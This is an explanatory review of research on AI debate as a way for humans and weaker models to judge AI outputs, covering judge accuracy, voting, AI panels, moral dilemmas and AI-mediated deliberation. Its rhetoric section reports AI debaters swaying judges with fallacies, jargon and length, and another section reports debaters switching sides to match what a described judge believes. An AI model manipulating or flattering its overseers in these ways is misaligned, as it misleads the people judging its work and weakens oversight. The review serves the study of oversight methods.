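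Debate also made judges' confidence more informative than consultancy did, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after consultancy was a worse guide than a constant 50%.

However, the study is a weak test of whether debate works for judges with opposed beliefs. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so people's general outlook on COVID-19 hardly affected how many of these claims they got right.

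### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which a false general belief leads people to a wrong specific answer. In one example, participants first said whether humans had developed reliable supersonic aircraft, then chose between two accounts of US policy in the 1970s. The true account was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

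The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements like this on ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. The five human experiments had 507 participants, and each person either read one debate or took part in one consultancy.

In the basic debate experiment, which had 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with a true one. Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. The gap between the two groups shrank from 42 percentage points to 26, so debate reduced the effect of their starting beliefs but didn't remove it.

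Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Comparing the two groups probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Their final scores differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance with so few people. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

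In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which is not significantly better than guessing. If debate had corrected their general belief about supersonic aircraft, they should have done better on other questions about these aircraft, but the study was too small to show whether they did.

### Voting and discussion among people

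Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining several judges' answers. Under majority voting, three people who had read the same debate each had one vote. Under confidence-weighted voting, more confident judges' votes counted for more, so one very confident judge could outvote two hesitant ones.

These voters never met. The researchers put together 72 groups of three afterwards, using answers that people had given individually.

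In the discussion experiments, by contrast, two to four judges read a debate, answered alone, and then discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. The judges didn't have to agree, and each gave a final answer privately. In a mixed version, one person exchanged arguments with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements.

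| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (groups correct) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote (groups correct) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people (individuals correct) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models (people correct) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting did best, but it beat majority voting by only two groups out of 72. Most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. About 61% of individual judges in the debate and discussion experiments answered correctly after reading a debate, almost as high a share as among groups that voted by majority.

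Weighting by confidence makes sense here because confident judges were more often right. Of the judges whose confidence was at least 75 after the debate, 74% had the correct answer. The same check isn't possible for the dementia joke because it has no agreed answer.

Discussion among people did not improve accuracy. Of the 127 participants, 4.7% switched to the right answer during the chat and 5.5% switched to the wrong one.

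### AI judges and uniform panels

AI judges benefited less from debate than people did. With no belief added to their instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

To imitate judges with different beliefs, the researchers put a true or false general belief into each model's instructions. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts further apart, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly corrected itself, as its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may partly reflect how models follow instructions, because the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned belief and to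 revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

Rahman and colleagues made GPT-4o a more accurate judge by giving it the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With debaters who knew these profiles, GPT-4o judges given a profile were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. But the profiles didn't make the model judge like the people it was imitating. After debates, it gave the same answer as the matching person 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated.

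Carro and colleagues then formed panels of three or seven AI judges, in which those with the true belief were a majority or minority by one. Each judge read the debate and answered alone. The judges then stated their main points, replied to one another and gave a final verdict. They had to reach a consensus under one rule but could keep disagreeing under the other.

The consensus rule made three-judge panels less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority were talked out of correct answers. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

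When judges were allowed to keep disagreeing, those in the minority still changed their answers more often than those in the majority. Minority judges who were right were no less likely to change than those who were wrong. The table shows how often minority judges changed their answers.

| Panel | Judges in a correct minority | Judges in a wrong minority |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
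| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, where every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels the pattern reversed, though the reversal was statistically significant only for panels of seven. Deliberation also raised the accuracy of seven-judge diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The diverse panels mixed up to five models and gave them different demographic profiles, so it's unclear which kind of diversity helped. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they have few independent reasons to offer one another.

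These figures may not apply to people. In the human discussions, people switched to the right answer about as often as to the wrong one, and the researchers didn't compare uniform groups of people with diverse ones.

### Rhetoric and framing

How a debater argues can sway even judges with no stake in the question. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people one debate each about one of four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: opening with a piece of evidence chosen to colour what followed, using fallacious reasoning, adding professional-sounding jargon or arguing at greater length.

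The researchers gave each device to the truthful side in some debates and to the false side in others. They then fitted the model

P(judge picks side A) = σ(α + βX)

where X is 1 if side A used a device, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The average shift towards the side using a device is

½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

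Using one of the devices gave a side an advantage of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, that side would win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was telling the truth. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, because only a fraction of the judges saw each device.

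The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also told the debaters which devices to use, so the study shows what training could reinforce if debaters are rewarded for winning, but not that models would learn these devices in training.

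Judges who spotted the manipulation seemed to resist it. Of the 88 who correctly named the side using a manipulative device, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But they named the side after giving their verdict, and having just rejected a side may have made them more willing to call it manipulative.

Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order. But the truthful side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it went second may have been harder.

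A debater can steer a judge without any of these devices. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that true statements can influence how a judge interprets the evidence, even in a debate that ends with the correct verdict. In a debate about the dementia joke, one side might say that the grandfather can't help being ill, and the other that many families cope with dementia by laughing about it. Both statements could be true, and the verdict might depend on which one seemed more important to the judge.

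People can also mislead themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation.

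Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given 75%. The experiment didn't test a debate with several rounds, in which an opponent might have supplied the evidence people failed to find. But it suggests that judges who already know or guess what a trusted AI system thinks may not start a debate with an open mind.

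### Why accuracy can't be scored for values

All these experiments used questions with known answers. In the supersonic aircraft study, 19 of 92 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. Suppose a debate about the dementia joke had the same effect, with 19 people switching from "acceptable" to "harmful" and four switching the other way. People who object to the joke would say that the debate had helped the 19 recognise the harm. People who accept it could say that a skilful debater had persuaded the 19 of something false. There is no known answer to settle which group is right.

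Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics for this reason. They note that a subjective question could reveal whether debate changes people's minds, but changing their minds wouldn't necessarily mean they judged better. They plan to study such questions separately, using other measures like bias and fairness.

The existing results still matter for the factual part of a dispute about values, since debate corrected more of people's factual mistakes than it caused.

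### Moral questions with an AI judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, with debates on 145 questions that had no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as a conflict between keeping a promise and obeying the law. Four AI models debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the only judge.

The researchers first asked each debater for its own answer several times and in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. They then described a judge who held the opposite view and let the debater choose which side to defend. The debaters often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. A debater that adapts like this would defend the dementia joke to one judge and condemn it to another, and it could win both debates without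 either judge learning anything about the joke.

When both sides presented their arguments at the same time, Haiku gave its more common answer to each question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. With 24 verdicts per question, a judge choosing at random would average about 58%. The researchers suggest that Haiku was largely following its prior beliefs. One side of many dilemmas may also have been easier to defend. They didn't record Haiku's answers before the debates, so the results can't separate these explanations.

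If the first explanation is right, the choice of judge matters more than the debate. If two judges lean opposite ways on a question and each follows their leaning 85% of the time, they would reach opposite verdicts in about 75% of debates (0.85² + 0.15²).

The study also found that two reasonable substitutes for accuracy, how often a debater wins and how highly its arguments are rated, conflict. Debaters won more often when they defended their own answer. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. Without an answer key, a researcher can't tell whether the more persuasive arguments or the more highly rated ones were better for the judge.

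### Deliberation that measures agreement

Studies of human deliberation avoid the problem by measuring whether people come to agree. The largest, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

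Group members wrote their opinions privately and never spoke to one another. The mediator, called the Habermas Machine, drafted several statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose which drafts to show. The members ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The mediator then produced revised statements for a final vote.

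Tessler and colleagues measured agreement before and after as

group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, on a scale where a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 100 if it is unanimous. One person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise amounts to about one such move in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views wasn't enough to raise it.

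The measure doesn't show which side people move to. A group that splits 70/30 over the dementia joke scores 40, and it would score 100 if everyone came to accept the joke or if everyone came to object to it. In the actual discussions, the majority grew in 29–32% of cases and the minority in 20–26%, so opinion moved somewhat towards the majority. But the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although the minority made up 29% of the group on average.

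People can also endorse a statement without changing their minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. All five members might endorse "Jokes about illness need care" and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell this one. The same paper suggests that a mediator could instead state what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which would be more useful to a developer deciding how to handle the joke. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's more basic objection that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

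Discussion also doesn't always bring people together. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that people's private ratings of moral dilemmas became more similar after they talked. But the 15 members of a New Zealand citizens' jury, described in *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, became firmer in their views and more polarised after four days of expert evidence and discussion. When Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, opinion shifted in a common direction on five of nine issues but not at all on Brexit. Mediation may therefore work less well where views are already entrenched.

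Moral opinions can also keep changing without anyone knowing which version is best. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9% of first reactions to a dilemma were utilitarian, meaning they favoured the best overall outcome even at someone's expense. The share fell to 43.7% after people thought about it alone and to 37.0% after they discussed it in a group. A developer who collected labels at each stage would get three different results.

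### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would need people who differ in values that bear on the question, and researchers would have to measure those values beforehand. For the dementia joke, they might recruit people who think comedians may joke about anything and people who think illness is off limits. Each person would judge disputed replies alone, and researchers would then randomly assign them to a debate, a consultancy or more time to think. Researchers would need several measures instead of the single accuracy score.

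| What to measure | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on factual points, such as where the user plans to tell the joke | Whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs |
| The gap between the groups' verdicts before and after | How much of the dispute depended on those beliefs |
| Verdicts when the debaters swap order or change style | Whether presentation is driving the result |
| Private verdicts a month later | Whether people really changed their minds |
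| Whether people on the losing side accept the decision | Whether they consider the process fair |

A smaller gap between the two groups' verdicts after a debate would be encouraging if people had corrected a factual mistake, but worrying if their verdicts also changed whenever a debater used more jargon. A debate that left the gap unchanged wouldn't be a failure if both groups now understood what they disagreed about.

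The test would have to be large. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of the other accept the joke without a debate, and a debate narrows the gap to 75% versus 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 2,500 people if each judged one reply. They could use fewer if each person judged many replies.

One version of the test would go back to using an answer key. Suppose again that a company bans jokes about illnesses of old age, and that the people who wrote the ban decide which of 200 replies break it. Researchers could then recruit supporters and opponents of the ban, ask both groups to apply it, and count each group's errors with and without a debate. If opponents wrongly passed 30% of the banned jokes without a debate and supporters only 15%, researchers would check whether debate brought the opponents' error rate down to the supporters'. This would show whether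 debate can help people enforce a rule they reject, though not whether the rule is right.
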